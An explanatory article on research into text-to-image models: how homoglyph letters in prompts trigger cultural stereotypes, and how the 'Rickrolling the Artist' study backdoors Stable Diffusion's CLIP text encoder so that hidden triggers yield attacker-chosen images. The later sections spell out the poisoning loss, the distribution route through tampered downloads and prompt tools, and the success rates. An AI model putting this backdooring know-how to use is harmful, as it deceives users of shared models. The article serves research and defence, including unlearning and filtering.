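# Homoglyph and backdoor studies of text-to-image models by hessian.AI researchers

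## What did the researchers study, and how does an image generator read a prompt?

A text-to-image model is a program that generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. Two linked studies from Darmstadt, Germany, examined how much a single character in the prompt can change the image. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found that replacing one Latin letter with a letter from another alphabet, even one that looks the same, can fill the image with stereotypes of the culture that uses that alphabet. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered the component that processes the prompt so that such a letter, or an emoji, makes the model generate an image of an attacker's choosing.

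Both studies used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and modify. The homoglyph study also tested DALL-E 2, which OpenAI ran as a paid online service. The effect in both studies comes from the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers.

### From sixteen characters to a picture

Suppose a user types "a boat on a lake" into Stable Diffusion. The computer stores the prompt as sixteen numbers, one for each character, including spaces.

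A small program called the tokenizer cuts the row into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. Stable Diffusion uses the tokenizer and text encoder from CLIP, a system that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens comes from byte pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. "Boat" and "lake" are common enough to have their own tokens, so the prompt becomes five tokens, plus a start token and an end token.

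The text encoder then assigns each token a list of several hundred numbers. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. Layer by layer, it adjusts each list according to the surrounding tokens, so "lake" after "frozen" ends up with different numbers from "lake" after "boat on a". In CLIP's encoder, a token affects only its own numbers and those of the tokens after it. Changing a letter in "boat" therefore also shifts the numbers for "on", "a", "lake" and the end marker.

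The result is an embedding, the list of numbers an encoder computes for a text or an image. CLIP itself keeps only the list at the end marker and uses it as a summary of the whole text. Stable Diffusion keeps the list at every position, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face, a site where many developers share their models.

Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of noise to a real image and train a network to predict what they added. Working on full-size pictures is slow, and training the strongest models that do so took as much computing as a single graphics processor can do in 150 to 1,000 days. Rombach and colleagues therefore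 first compress the image with a separate network that drops detail the eye hardly notices. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion works on a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, which is 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

The prompt enters at every cleaning step, through a mechanism known as cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each region of the half-finished image has a query (a row of Q), and each token position has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), both computed from the text encoder's output. The network compares a region's query with all the keys and divides the resulting scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The region receives a mixture of the values in proportion to these weights, so a patch that is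 turning into a hull can draw mostly on "boat" while the patch below it draws on "lake".

Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a course notebook that runs the process in code, takes 30 such steps. At each step it makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and multiplies the difference between them by 7.5 to strengthen the prompt's influence on the image. A last network, the decoder, then expands the finished grid into an image in a single pass. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and settings start from identical noise, so any difference between their images comes from the prompt. The homoglyph study used fixed seeds in Stable Diffusion for this reason.

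In the original method of Rombach and colleagues, the text encoder and the denoising network learn together. Stable Diffusion's developers instead took CLIP's finished text encoder and left it unchanged while they trained the rest, according to the model card for the first version, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*. The encoder is thus a ready-made part from another developer, and anyone can replace it with a different copy. The prompt affects the picture only through the encoder, and no later stage checks the encoder's output against the words the user typed.

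DALL-E 2 works slightly differently. It computes a CLIP embedding of the text, uses another network to convert that into a matching image embedding, and generates the picture from the result. Its output therefore also depends on how CLIP encodes the prompt.

### How CLIP learned to match texts and images

CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder, which Radford and colleagues trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. The core of the list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, which biased the collection towards English.

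Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to predict the exact words that go with an image. This was slow because people can describe the same photograph in so many ways. They settled on the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

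"Similarity" here means cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths. For example, if the prompt "a boat on a lake" had the invented two-number embedding (3, 4) and a photograph of a sailing boat had (4, 3), the top would be 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both lengths would be 5, so the cosine similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. If a photograph of a tax form had the embedding (4, −3), the products would cancel out and its similarity to the prompt would be 0. Length doesn't affect the result, so (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 with (3, 4), the highest possible value.

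Both Darmstadt studies use this measure throughout to compare texts with images and one encoder's output with another's. The measure is limited because a high value means only that CLIP places two things close together, and CLIP learned what belongs together from whatever people had put on the internet.

### One letter to the eye, three to the machine

Computers store text according to Unicode, a standard that gives every character of the world's writing systems its own number. Letters from different scripts, such as Latin, Greek and Cyrillic, have different numbers even if they look the same. For example, several scripts contain a small round letter that looks like the Latin "o", and each of these letters has its own number.

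| Letter | Script and name | Unicode number | In decimal | Bytes in the common UTF-8 format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | Latin small o | U+006F | 111 | 6F |
| о | Cyrillic small o | U+043E | 1086 | D0 BE |
| ο | Greek small omicron | U+03BF | 959 | CE BF |

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different numbers. Most fonts draw the same circle for the Latin "o" (111), the Cyrillic "о" (1086) and the Greek "ο" (959), so a reader cannot tell them apart. The program receives only the numbers, which are as different to it as those for "o" and "q". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting such confusions, starts from the fact that machines easily distinguish any two character sequences but people may not.

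Replacing the Latin o in "boat" with a Cyrillic о leaves the prompt "a boat on a lake" looking the same to the user, but the altered word is not in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The tokenizer has to build it from smaller pieces, one of which contains a letter that appeared mostly in other contexts in CLIP's training data. Struppek and colleagues chose the Latin o for most of their experiments because it has more look-alikes than any other letter.

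Criminals used homoglyphs long before image generators existed. They register a web address in which one letter of a bank's or shop's name is replaced with a lookalike from another script, and visitors who trust the familiar name hand over a password or install malicious software. Researchers had described the trick by 2002. The Unicode standard mainly addresses cases like this, where an application can restrict the characters allowed in an address or user name. It doesn't restrict ordinary text, which includes prompts.

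Language software was just as easy to mislead. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked translation systems, search engines and other programs with changes that no reader would notice: homoglyphs, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text. One change could significantly reduce a vulnerable system's performance, and three could functionally break most of the models. The attacks worked on commercial products from Microsoft and Google, and required no knowledge of how the systems worked inside. Boucher and colleagues advised cleaning the input first, as conventional software has long done.

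Boucher and colleagues made systems perform worse. The homoglyph study shows a different kind of error, in which an image generator given a prompt with a foreign letter often still produces a good picture, but one that depicts a different culture.

### A misleading input and a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a program shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, suppose someone with access to the training data of a program that identifies road signs pastes a small yellow square onto a few hundred pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The program learns to recognise ordinary signs, but it also learns that the yellow square, the trigger, means "speed limit". Tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the square. If somebody then puts a square yellow sticker on a real stop sign, the program identifies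 it as a speed limit sign.

The same program can also fail without any tampering. An attacker might discover by trial and error that a certain pattern of scratches makes a properly trained sign reader report a speed limit. The attacker has then found an input that the model handles badly, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

In the homoglyph study, Struppek and colleagues assume a person who can only type prompts and look at the resulting images. If that person puts a Cyrillic о in a prompt, the image reflects whatever the model happened to associate with that letter during training. This doesn't have to be an attack, since a user may add a foreign letter to steer the image towards their own culture. Raphaël Millière had already misled image generators in 2022 with invented words, but those used ordinary Latin letters and a reader would probably have spotted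 them.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting put a backdoor into the text encoder. The title of their paper, *Rickrolling the Artist*, refers to an internet prank in which a harmless-looking link opens a Rick Astley music video. The attacker has to produce an altered copy of the encoder and get other people to use it, which is much harder than typing an odd letter, but can then choose both the trigger and what it does. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) had already used look-alike letters as triggers against language software, on the grounds that a human inspector would not notice them.

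The same Cyrillic о in the same prompt can have different effects, depending on which copy of the text encoder is installed. In an untouched copy, it brings out an association from the training data. If someone has poisoned the encoder by changing its weights to contain a backdoor, the letter can instead replace the boat and the lake with something else.

### Authors and publication history

The homoglyph study appeared as a preprint on 19 September 2022, under the title *The Biased Artist*, and the backdoor preprint followed on 4 November. The backdoor paper was formally published first, at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in Paris in October 2023. The homoglyph paper came out under its present title in December 2023, in volume 78 of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

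The journal version of the first study contains a repair method, homoglyph unlearning, which further trains a text encoder to treat chosen homoglyphs as their Latin counterparts. Struppek and colleagues say that backdoor attacks, the subject of the second study, inspired it. The journal version also uses a hundred Stable Diffusion images for each combination of prompt and character, up from ten in an earlier preprint. In 2024 Struppek presented the work in a best-paper talk at a workshop on data problems at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

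Only some of the researchers list hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence, as an affiliation, though people often link both papers with it. In both, Lukas Struppek and Dominik Hintersdorf list only the Technical University of Darmstadt. Kristian Kersting, the senior author of both, also lists hessian.AI, the university's Centre for Cognitive Science and the German artificial intelligence centre DFKI. The homoglyph paper has three more authors, all with a Darmstadt affiliation. Felix Friedrich also lists hessian.AI, and Manuel Brack also lists DFKI. Patrick Schramowski also lists hessian.AI, DFKI and LAION, the organisation that compiled the image-text collection used to train Stable Diffusion.

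Hessian.AI is a joint research centre of 13 universities in the German state of Hesse, set up to do basic research and pass the results on to industry and society. The state funds it, and its main site is at the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). TU Darmstadt's *12 Million Euros for AI Center hessian.AI* names Kersting as its co-director.

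## Why can one foreign letter change the culture shown in an image?

Given the prompt "A photo of an actress", DALL-E 2 generates women of various cultural backgrounds. When Struppek and colleagues replaced the "o" in "of" with the Korean letter ㅇ, the images showed Korean-looking women. The Arabic letter ه and a round zero from the Oriya script of eastern India shifted faces, clothing and jewellery towards Arab and Indian stereotypes. The word "of" doesn't describe the actress, so the cultural change must come from the letter.

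Changing the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" had a similar effect. With a Latin A, DALL-E 2 produced cities in a mix of styles. A Greek Α led to traditional Greek architecture, and two of the images resembled Athens with Mount Lycabettus in view. The Scandinavian Å led to small, colourful houses by the water, as in Bergen or Trondheim. For "A photo of a flag", a Latin A tended to produce American flags, a Greek one Greek flags, and a Cyrillic one flags of many European countries. The paper prints all four images that DALL-E 2 returned for each request, so the researchers could pick the best prompts but not the best images.

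A foreign letter can also remove something from the picture. In an earlier preprint, Struppek and colleagues replaced the B of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic В, and DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the tower. An Arabic letter in "Wall" likewise removed the wall from images for "The Great Wall in fog", while removing New York took a Greek letter in each word of its name. Whether a foreign letter changes the culture or removes the object probably depends on its position. A swap in "of" leaves the important words intact, but a swap in "Ben" breaks up the name that the encoder learned to associate with the tower.

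### Measuring the shift

To put a number on the cultural effect, Struppek and colleagues defined the Relative Bias:

Relative Bias = (1/N) · Σ [S(x̃, z) − S(x, z)] / S(x, z)

Here x is an image from the plain prompt, x̃ is an image from the same prompt with a foreign character added, and z is a version of the prompt that names the expected culture. S is the cosine similarity between image and text, and the formula averages over N pairs of images.

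In an example with invented numbers, an image generated from "A small town" has a similarity of 0.20 to "A small Greek town", and the image made with the Greek letter ο in the prompt has 0.28, a rise of 0.08/0.20, or 40%. If the similarity for "A famous monument" rises from 0.25 to 0.30, or by 20%, the Relative Bias over both prompts is 30%. A negative value would mean that the images had moved away from the culture.

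The researchers wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other subjects such as food, clothing and religion. They tested five characters on Stable Diffusion v1.5, generating a hundred images per prompt with each character and a hundred without, using the same seeds. They computed the similarities with OpenCLIP, which was trained on different data from the CLIP encoder inside Stable Diffusion and was therefore less likely to share the image generator's associations.

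They also showed the images to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked it, for instance, whether the people had an African appearance. The table gives the percentage of images for which BLIP-2 answered yes, first without the character and then with it.

| Character | People | Buildings | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο | 0.8 → 9.8 | 6.9 → 54.5 | 8.9 → 43.3 |
| Cyrillic о | 0.5 → 1.3 | 0 → 10.5 | 1.9 → 8.9 |
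| Arabic ه | 4.7 → 45.4 | 0 → 39.1 | 15.8 → 60.0 |
| Korean ㅇ | 0.8 → 67.7 | 0 → 3.4 | 21.8 → 55.7 |
| "African" ọ | 12.3 → 99.1 | 0.9 → 34.8 | 19.7 → 64.1 |

The Relative Bias shows the same overall pattern. The Greek letter mainly affects buildings, which the researchers attribute to the distinctive look of ancient Greek architecture. The Korean letter has a strong effect on people and hardly any on buildings. The Cyrillic letter has a weak effect throughout.

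Labeling ọ "African" is a simplification, because the letter belongs to an alphabet for African languages but Vietnamese also uses it. It produced African-looking people in Stable Diffusion and Vietnamese people in DALL-E 2, so its cultural effect depends on what each model learned.

Both scores depend on how another model associates images with cultures. When Struppek and colleagues replaced "African" in the comparison text with adjectives for the ten most populous African countries, most gave a similar result, but "Egyptian", "South African" and "Algerian" gave low values. They suspect that OpenCLIP had not learned to connect "Algerian" with stereotypically African images. In the later paper *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026), three people matched 450 images to cultures, and a CLIP-based judge agreed with the majority 78.2% of the time. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter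 and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which automated scores conflicted with human perception, though human ratings of culture were also hard to repeat.

A bigger problem is that the researchers measured a different manipulation from the one in the examples. They inserted the character between words, as in "A small ο town", where it takes the place of an adjective. They did this to avoid side effects from damaging a word. In the attack they warn about, someone swaps a letter inside a word, where the user won't notice it. The 99.1% for ọ therefore doesn't measure how often a hidden swap would work. The evidence for swaps is a set of example images.

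Most of the prompts were also very short. In a long prompt for a fashion portrait, with terms like "studio photography" and "hyperdetailed", one foreign letter had less effect and sometimes no visible effect. Using two or three foreign letters partly restored the effect. Explicit details such as blonde hair could also suppress it. The results for DALL-E 2 are even less certain, because the service didn't let users fix the seed and the researchers could afford only four images per prompt. The values show the same trend as those for Stable Diffusion but vary much more.

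### Tracing the effect to the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues suspected that the text encoder caused the cultural shift. They computed CLIP embeddings for single letters from several scripts and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar embeddings near each other in a two-dimensional plot. Letters from the same script formed clusters. This shows that the encoder distinguishes scripts, but not that it associates Korean letters, for example, with Korea.

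To check for a link to culture, they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which other researchers had adapted from a psychological test for unconscious associations. The Greek version compares ten Latin letters (set A) and ten Greek letters (set B) with seven Western words, such as "American" and "Berlin" (set X), and seven Greek ones, such as "Athens" and "Crete" (set Y). For each word w it computes

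s(w, A, B) = (mean similarity of w to the letters in A) − (mean similarity of w to the letters in B)

The score is positive if the word is closer to the Latin letters. The effect size d is the mean score of the Western words minus the mean score of the Greek words, divided by the standard deviation of all fourteen scores. A d of 0 means the two groups have the same mean score, and with groups of equal size d can't exceed 2.

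For CLIP, the effect size d was 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Greek and Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for the African letters. To rule out chance, the test compares the real grouping with other ways to split the same fourteen words into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 possible splits, and the p-value for Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic was 0.0003, or about one in 3,432, so the real grouping was the most extreme. The African result was weaker (p = 0.021), perhaps because other languages use those letters too.

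The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with no foreign letter in the prompt. The researchers subtracted the embedding of the Latin o from that of the Arabic ه and added the difference to the embedding of "A man sitting at a table". The images then showed Arab stereotypes, much as they had when the letter was in the text. The same method worked with the Korean letter. Shifting the encoder's output is therefore enough to cause the effect, provided the rest of the generator can draw the culture.

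CLIP's training captions were mostly English, and the few that contained Korean letters probably came with pictures of Korean people and things. There were too few of these captions for the encoder to learn much Korean, but enough for it to associate Korean letters with such pictures. If this explanation is right, an encoder trained on plenty of Korean text should rely less on the letter as a clue.

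The researchers tested this with M-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages. Its effect sizes ranged from −0.46 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant. M-CLIP's embeddings don't fit Stable Diffusion, so they generated images with AltDiffusion-m18, a similar generator that supports 18 languages. The effect shrank but didn't disappear. BLIP-2 recognised a Korean appearance in 24% of the images of people made with the Korean letter, compared with 67.7% for Stable Diffusion v1.5. For Greek buildings, the figure was 20.5%, down from 54.5%. With ọ, fewer than 1% of the people looked African.

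In Stable Diffusion v2.1, which uses a different encoder, the Relative Bias was smaller overall and almost zero for the Cyrillic letter and ọ, but larger for the Korean letter. However, when BLIP-2 was used to check for Vietnamese style this time, it gave a yes answer for 51.9% of the images of buildings with ọ in the prompt, up from none without the letter. The Relative Bias is also harder to trust here, because v2.1's encoder comes from the same OpenCLIP family as the model used to measure it.

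### Removing the effect

Homoglyph unlearning, the repair that Struppek and colleagues propose, changes only the text encoder. They start with two identical copies of the encoder, keep one (E) fixed and train the other (E′) to minimise this loss:

L = − mean S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ mean S(E(z′), E′(z′ ⊕ h))

The first part of the loss uses ordinary prompts z and trains the new encoder to produce the same embeddings as the old one, to preserve what it has already learned. The second part covers each homoglyph h on a chosen list. The symbol ⊕ means that h replaces one Latin letter in the prompt z′. If z′ is "a boat on a lake", the new encoder is trained to map the version with a Cyrillic о to the old encoder's embedding of the all-Latin version. With five homoglyphs, a perfect encoder would reach a loss of −6.

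Training took 500 steps and about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. Each step used 128 ordinary prompts and 128 for each of the five characters. This removed almost all of the bias. With the Korean letter in the prompt, the proportion of people whom BLIP-2 classified as looking Korean fell from 67.7% to 0.8%, the same as without the letter. The corresponding proportion for ọ fell from 99.1% to 13.9%, compared with 11.6% without the character.

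Image quality hardly changed. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images as a group differ from real ones, rose from 17.05 to 17.22. The encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from 69.82% to 68.66%.

The result is further evidence that the text encoder causes the cultural shift, since the researchers changed nothing else. They trained on letters swapped inside prompts but tested with characters inserted between words, so the repair carried over from one manipulation to the other. The repair's main weakness is that it covers only the characters on the researchers' list, which included five of the 149,186 in Unicode 15.

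A simpler remedy is a filter that scans each prompt for foreign characters and blocks the prompt, warns the user or replaces the characters with Latin ones. It requires almost no resources, but it keeps people from writing a name, a place or a dish in their own script, which is a problem particularly when the word has no Latin spelling. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also remove the filter.

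A filter must also define which letters count as foreign. Unicode classes both ọ and Å as Latin letters, so a filter that allows the whole Latin script would miss ọ, the character with the strongest effect on images of people in Stable Diffusion v1.5. A filter that allows only the basic English alphabet would also reject ordinary French, German and Vietnamese text.

Multilingual training avoids this trade-off because the model learns to process other scripts instead of ignoring them. But it requires training an image generator around a new encoder, which takes far more compute than 25 minutes of unlearning. The AltDiffusion results also suggest that some of the effect would remain. For an existing model and a known list of characters, unlearning looks like the better option.

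### A way round the Western default

It is debatable whether this effect should be removed. Image generators trained mainly on English captions tend to produce Western, especially American, images unless the user asks for something else. Struppek and colleagues point out that people could add a letter from their own script to get images closer to their own culture, and they consider this mostly harmless for subjects such as food or architecture. They are more concerned about images of people, since in their examples a swapped letter changes the apparent ethnicity of the man in "A police mugshot of a man". A malicious prompt tool could make such swaps without the user's knowledge.

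The argument is stronger as a criticism of the default than as advice to users. The letter triggers whatever stereotype the model has learned, which may have little to do with how the user lives. Someone who wants an image of a Greek town can also write "Greek", which is easier to understand and check.

### Language and script in later models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the single-letter test on current models. Later studies translate whole prompts, so they show whether a prompt's form still affects the culture in the image, but not whether one letter is enough to change it.

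In *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages* (2024), Mittal, Sudan and colleagues tested four generators in 30 languages and ten scripts. When asked in Punjabi for a swan, Stable Diffusion drew three men in turbans. The researchers used a program to caption the generated images and compared the captions with the original English descriptions. Stable Diffusion's average score fell from 64.5% for English prompts to about 8% for the Indic languages, while DALL-E 3's fell only from 65.7% to about 52%. DALL-E 3 failed mainly on a few languages, including Santali. For these, ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 to make images, identified the language and then made up a picture based on the culture. This resembles the homoglyph effect on a larger scale.

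Holtermann and colleagues set the language of a prompt against its meaning. They named 171 cultural identities in 14 languages, so that a prompt might ask for a German person in Finnish. They then measured whether the image was closer to the average of all images of German people or to the average of all images from Finnish prompts, with both averages taken across all seven models they tested:

score = S(image, average for the named culture) − S(image, average for the prompt's language)

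A negative score means the language had more influence. Six of the seven models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, had a negative average. The exception was AltDiffusion, which is multilingual. The averages were small, from −0.048 to 0.05, but the effect was often easy to see. For example, Stable Diffusion put trees into more than 68% of its images for Finnish prompts.

Holtermann and colleagues examined the encoders of two models layer by layer and found that the influence of the language grew in the later layers, which fits the Darmstadt explanation. The Finnish result also shows that a foreign script isn't necessary, since Finnish uses the Latin alphabet. Unfamiliar text seems to be enough for the model to fall back on associations with the language.

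Other studies find that the prompt's language has much less influence. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, report that current models often respond to prompts in other languages with culturally neutral or English-biased images. They conclude that the models contain the cultural knowledge but that the prompt doesn't activate it strongly enough. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compares English and Chinese prompts for scenes such as a person reacting to a self-driving car. Switching the language rarely changed a value score from positive to negative or the reverse, and none of the changes was statistically clear. However, this study scored only the values the images expressed, so clothes or buildings could still change.

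Many commercial services now pass the user's text to a language model, which rewrites it before the image generator receives it. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. When a prompt named a country, the rewriting added stereotypes. Prompts about Finland gained snow and pine trees even when the topic was advertising or politics. Prompts about the United States stayed closest to the version that named no country.

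To check that the rewriting was responsible, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that don't rewrite prompts. For Australia, kangaroos and the outback became typical features only with the rewritten prompts. The test covered only four English-speaking countries, with a smaller test for Switzerland.

DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in. A Cyrillic о may therefore never reach the image generator in these systems. The language model that rewrites the prompt could correct the letter as a typo, or it could add a Russian setting in English in response.

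## How can a text encoder be made to obey a hidden trigger?

Someone who controls Stable Diffusion's text encoder can control the images the model generates. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek and colleagues use this for an attack by building an association they choose into the encoder. The homoglyph study relied on associations that CLIP had learned by accident.

### A tampered part in an untouched generator

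The attacker downloads a public text encoder, changes its weights and shares the result. A developer might then set up Stable Diffusion with code from an online tutorial that loads the altered encoder from a web address slightly different from the official one. Everything else in the developer's copy is genuine, so nothing looks wrong until a prompt contains the trigger.

The attacker needs the original encoder and a collection of English sentences, which can come from any public dataset. They don't need CLIP's training data, any pictures, or knowledge of the victim's system. Developers mostly use CLIP's encoder as it is, so the backdoor usually doesn't have to survive further training. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis's earlier backdoor attack on CLIP required retraining the whole model, which takes hundreds of hours on graphics processors.

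The trigger also has to get into the prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a malicious tool for improving prompts, or post ready-made prompts online for others to copy. A homoglyph suits both methods because users can't tell it from an ordinary letter. If the trigger is an emoji or a common word, users may type it themselves. The experiments assume that the victim has installed the encoder and that the prompt contains the trigger, so they don't show how often an attacker would achieve both.

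### One loss for the trigger, one for everything else

As in homoglyph unlearning, one copy of the encoder, the "teacher" (E), stays fixed while training changes an identical copy, the "student" (E′), which becomes the poisoned encoder. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_utility = − mean S(E(w), E′(w))

L_backdoor = − mean S(E(y), E′(v ⊕ t))

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

S is again the cosine similarity. The utility loss is the same as the first part of the unlearning loss, except that w stands for clean prompts. It preserves the model's normal behaviour, which helps hide the backdoor. The backdoor loss uses prompts v into which the attacker has inserted the trigger t, and trains the student to produce the teacher's embedding of a different text, y.

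For example, let t be the Cyrillic о and y the text "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". When the student receives "a boat on a lake" in Latin letters, the utility loss pulls its output towards the teacher's embedding of that prompt. When the same prompt contains the Cyrillic о, the backdoor loss pulls the output towards the teacher's embedding of y. The image generator then draws Rick Astley. The generator needs no changes because it can already handle the kind of embedding the poisoned encoder produces.

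The weight β sets how much the backdoor loss counts towards the total, and Struppek and colleagues used 0.1. The student and teacher start out identical, so the utility loss begins at its minimum, −1, while triggered prompts have an average similarity to the target of only 0.22. After training, the similarity to the target rises to 0.89, while the similarity between student and teacher on clean prompts falls only slightly, to 0.98. With these averages, the total loss falls from −1.022 to −1.069.

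### Replacing the whole prompt or one feature

The Rick Astley example is a target prompt attack, in which the trigger makes the encoder encode a hidden description instead of the user's. The text y is the same for every training prompt.

A target attribute attack keeps most of the description and changes one feature of the image, such as the style or a person's clothing. Here y depends on the prompt. If the attribute is "black and white photo" and the trigger is in the word "on", the teacher receives "a boat black and white photo a lake". The student therefore learns to treat any word containing the trigger as the phrase "black and white photo".

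The word containing the trigger loses its own meaning, so the researchers put the trigger in extra keywords when they made their style examples. Prompts such as "Darth Vader sitting at a table, high quality, 4k" then produced the same subject in black and white, as pixel art or in the style of Van Gogh.

An existing word can also be the trigger. Struppek and colleagues linked "male" to "male covered in blood". The prompt "A photo of a male nurse" then produced a man with blood on him, while "A photo of a nurse" still produced a normal image. They also linked the names of politicians to other people, so that a prompt about Joe Biden playing tennis produced Barack Obama. A target attribute attack of this kind is probably harder to notice than one that replaces a boat with Rick Astley, because the user still gets roughly the picture they asked for.

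### What the attack achieved on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. The table compares the original encoder with three altered versions, using averages over five target prompts. ImageNet accuracy measures how often the text encoder, paired with CLIP's image encoder, matches a photograph to the right category name.

| Encoder | Similarity of triggered prompts to target | Similarity to original on clean prompts | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
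|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% |
| Both losses | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% |
| Utility loss only | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21% |

Without the utility loss, the encoder is useless for anything except the attack. The backdoor loss doesn't penalise the student for producing the target when the trigger is absent, so the easiest solution is probably to produce something close to the target for every prompt, which a user would notice at once. Training with the utility loss alone creates no backdoor, but the resulting encoder has about the same FID and accuracy as the fully poisoned one. This suggests that the small loss of quality comes from retraining the encoder, not from the backdoor.

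The researchers also used a clean CLIP model to compare the generated images with the target text, because a high similarity between embeddings doesn't guarantee the right picture. Images from triggered prompts scored 0.308 on average. Images that unaltered Stable Diffusion made directly from target prompts scored 0.303, though this average covered a larger set of prompts. The trigger therefore worked about as well as asking for the target image directly.

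The choice of trigger made almost no difference. Greek, Korean and Armenian letters gave nearly the same results as the Cyrillic о, and emojis at the end of "A photo of a beautiful owl" produced images with New York, a blue whale or ice cream. The homoglyph effect, by contrast, depends on what CLIP has learned about each script.

Struppek and colleagues also put up to 32 backdoors into a single encoder, each with its own trigger. As the number of target prompt backdoors grew, similarity to the targets fell and ImageNet accuracy declined slightly, but the triggers still produced the intended images. Target attribute backdoors showed no clear decline.

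The poisoned encoder also works outside image generators. The researchers put one with 32 target prompt backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, a program that searches billions of internet images for matches to a text. They searched for "A boat on a lake, oil painting" 32 times, each time with a different trigger in place of an o. The search returned pictures close to the hidden targets, such as a white teapot, a lunar eclipse and astronauts on the moon. They made no adjustments for this program, so one tampered encoder can affect every product that uses it.

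### Where the trigger fails

Parts of the user's prompt sometimes survive a target prompt attack, particularly when the trigger is in an added keyword. For "A zombie in the style of Picasso", removing every trace of the original request took more than one swapped letter. This is probably because a trigger near the end can't change the numbers CLIP computes for the words before it. It can still change the numbers for the filler tokens that Stable Diffusion adds to bring each prompt to a fixed length, which may be why an emoji at the end of a short prompt works.

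Target attribute attacks sometimes failed on subjects with a very distinctive look, such as the actor Steve Carell. The study tested only CLIP's encoder in Stable Diffusion, though Struppek and colleagues expected other systems to be just as vulnerable.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) largely confirm the success rates on Stable Diffusion v1.5 in *BackdoorDM*, an independent comparison. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures, to judge the images. A target prompt attack meant to turn dogs into cats produced a cat in 96.8% of the images but, as expected from an attack that discards the prompt, kept only 5.5% of the other details. This makes the method a poor choice for swapping a single object. EvilEdit, a rival method that alters the denoising network, kept 85% of the other details but produced the cat only 61% of the time.

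Lin and colleagues tested the Darmstadt method in a target attribute attack with "black and white photo" as the attribute. They measured a success rate of 96.3%, but the method preserved only 65.9% of the other details, compared with 90.7% for a rival method. They suspect the difference arises because the trigger damages a word of the prompt. The rival method took more than eight hours to install, while the Darmstadt method took nine minutes.

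### Erasing words and names

The same technique can remove unwanted concepts from a model. Struppek and colleagues used words such as "nude" and "naked" as triggers and an empty text as the target attribute. The poisoned encoder then processes "A painting of a nude woman" roughly as "A painting of a woman", and the example images no longer showed nudity. The researchers suggest using the same method for violence and propaganda.

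This protection removes listed words, but the image generator can still draw everything it could before. A prompt about taking a shower can still produce nudity, because the situation implies it even without any of those words. The evidence consists of example images, so it doesn't show how often the protection works.

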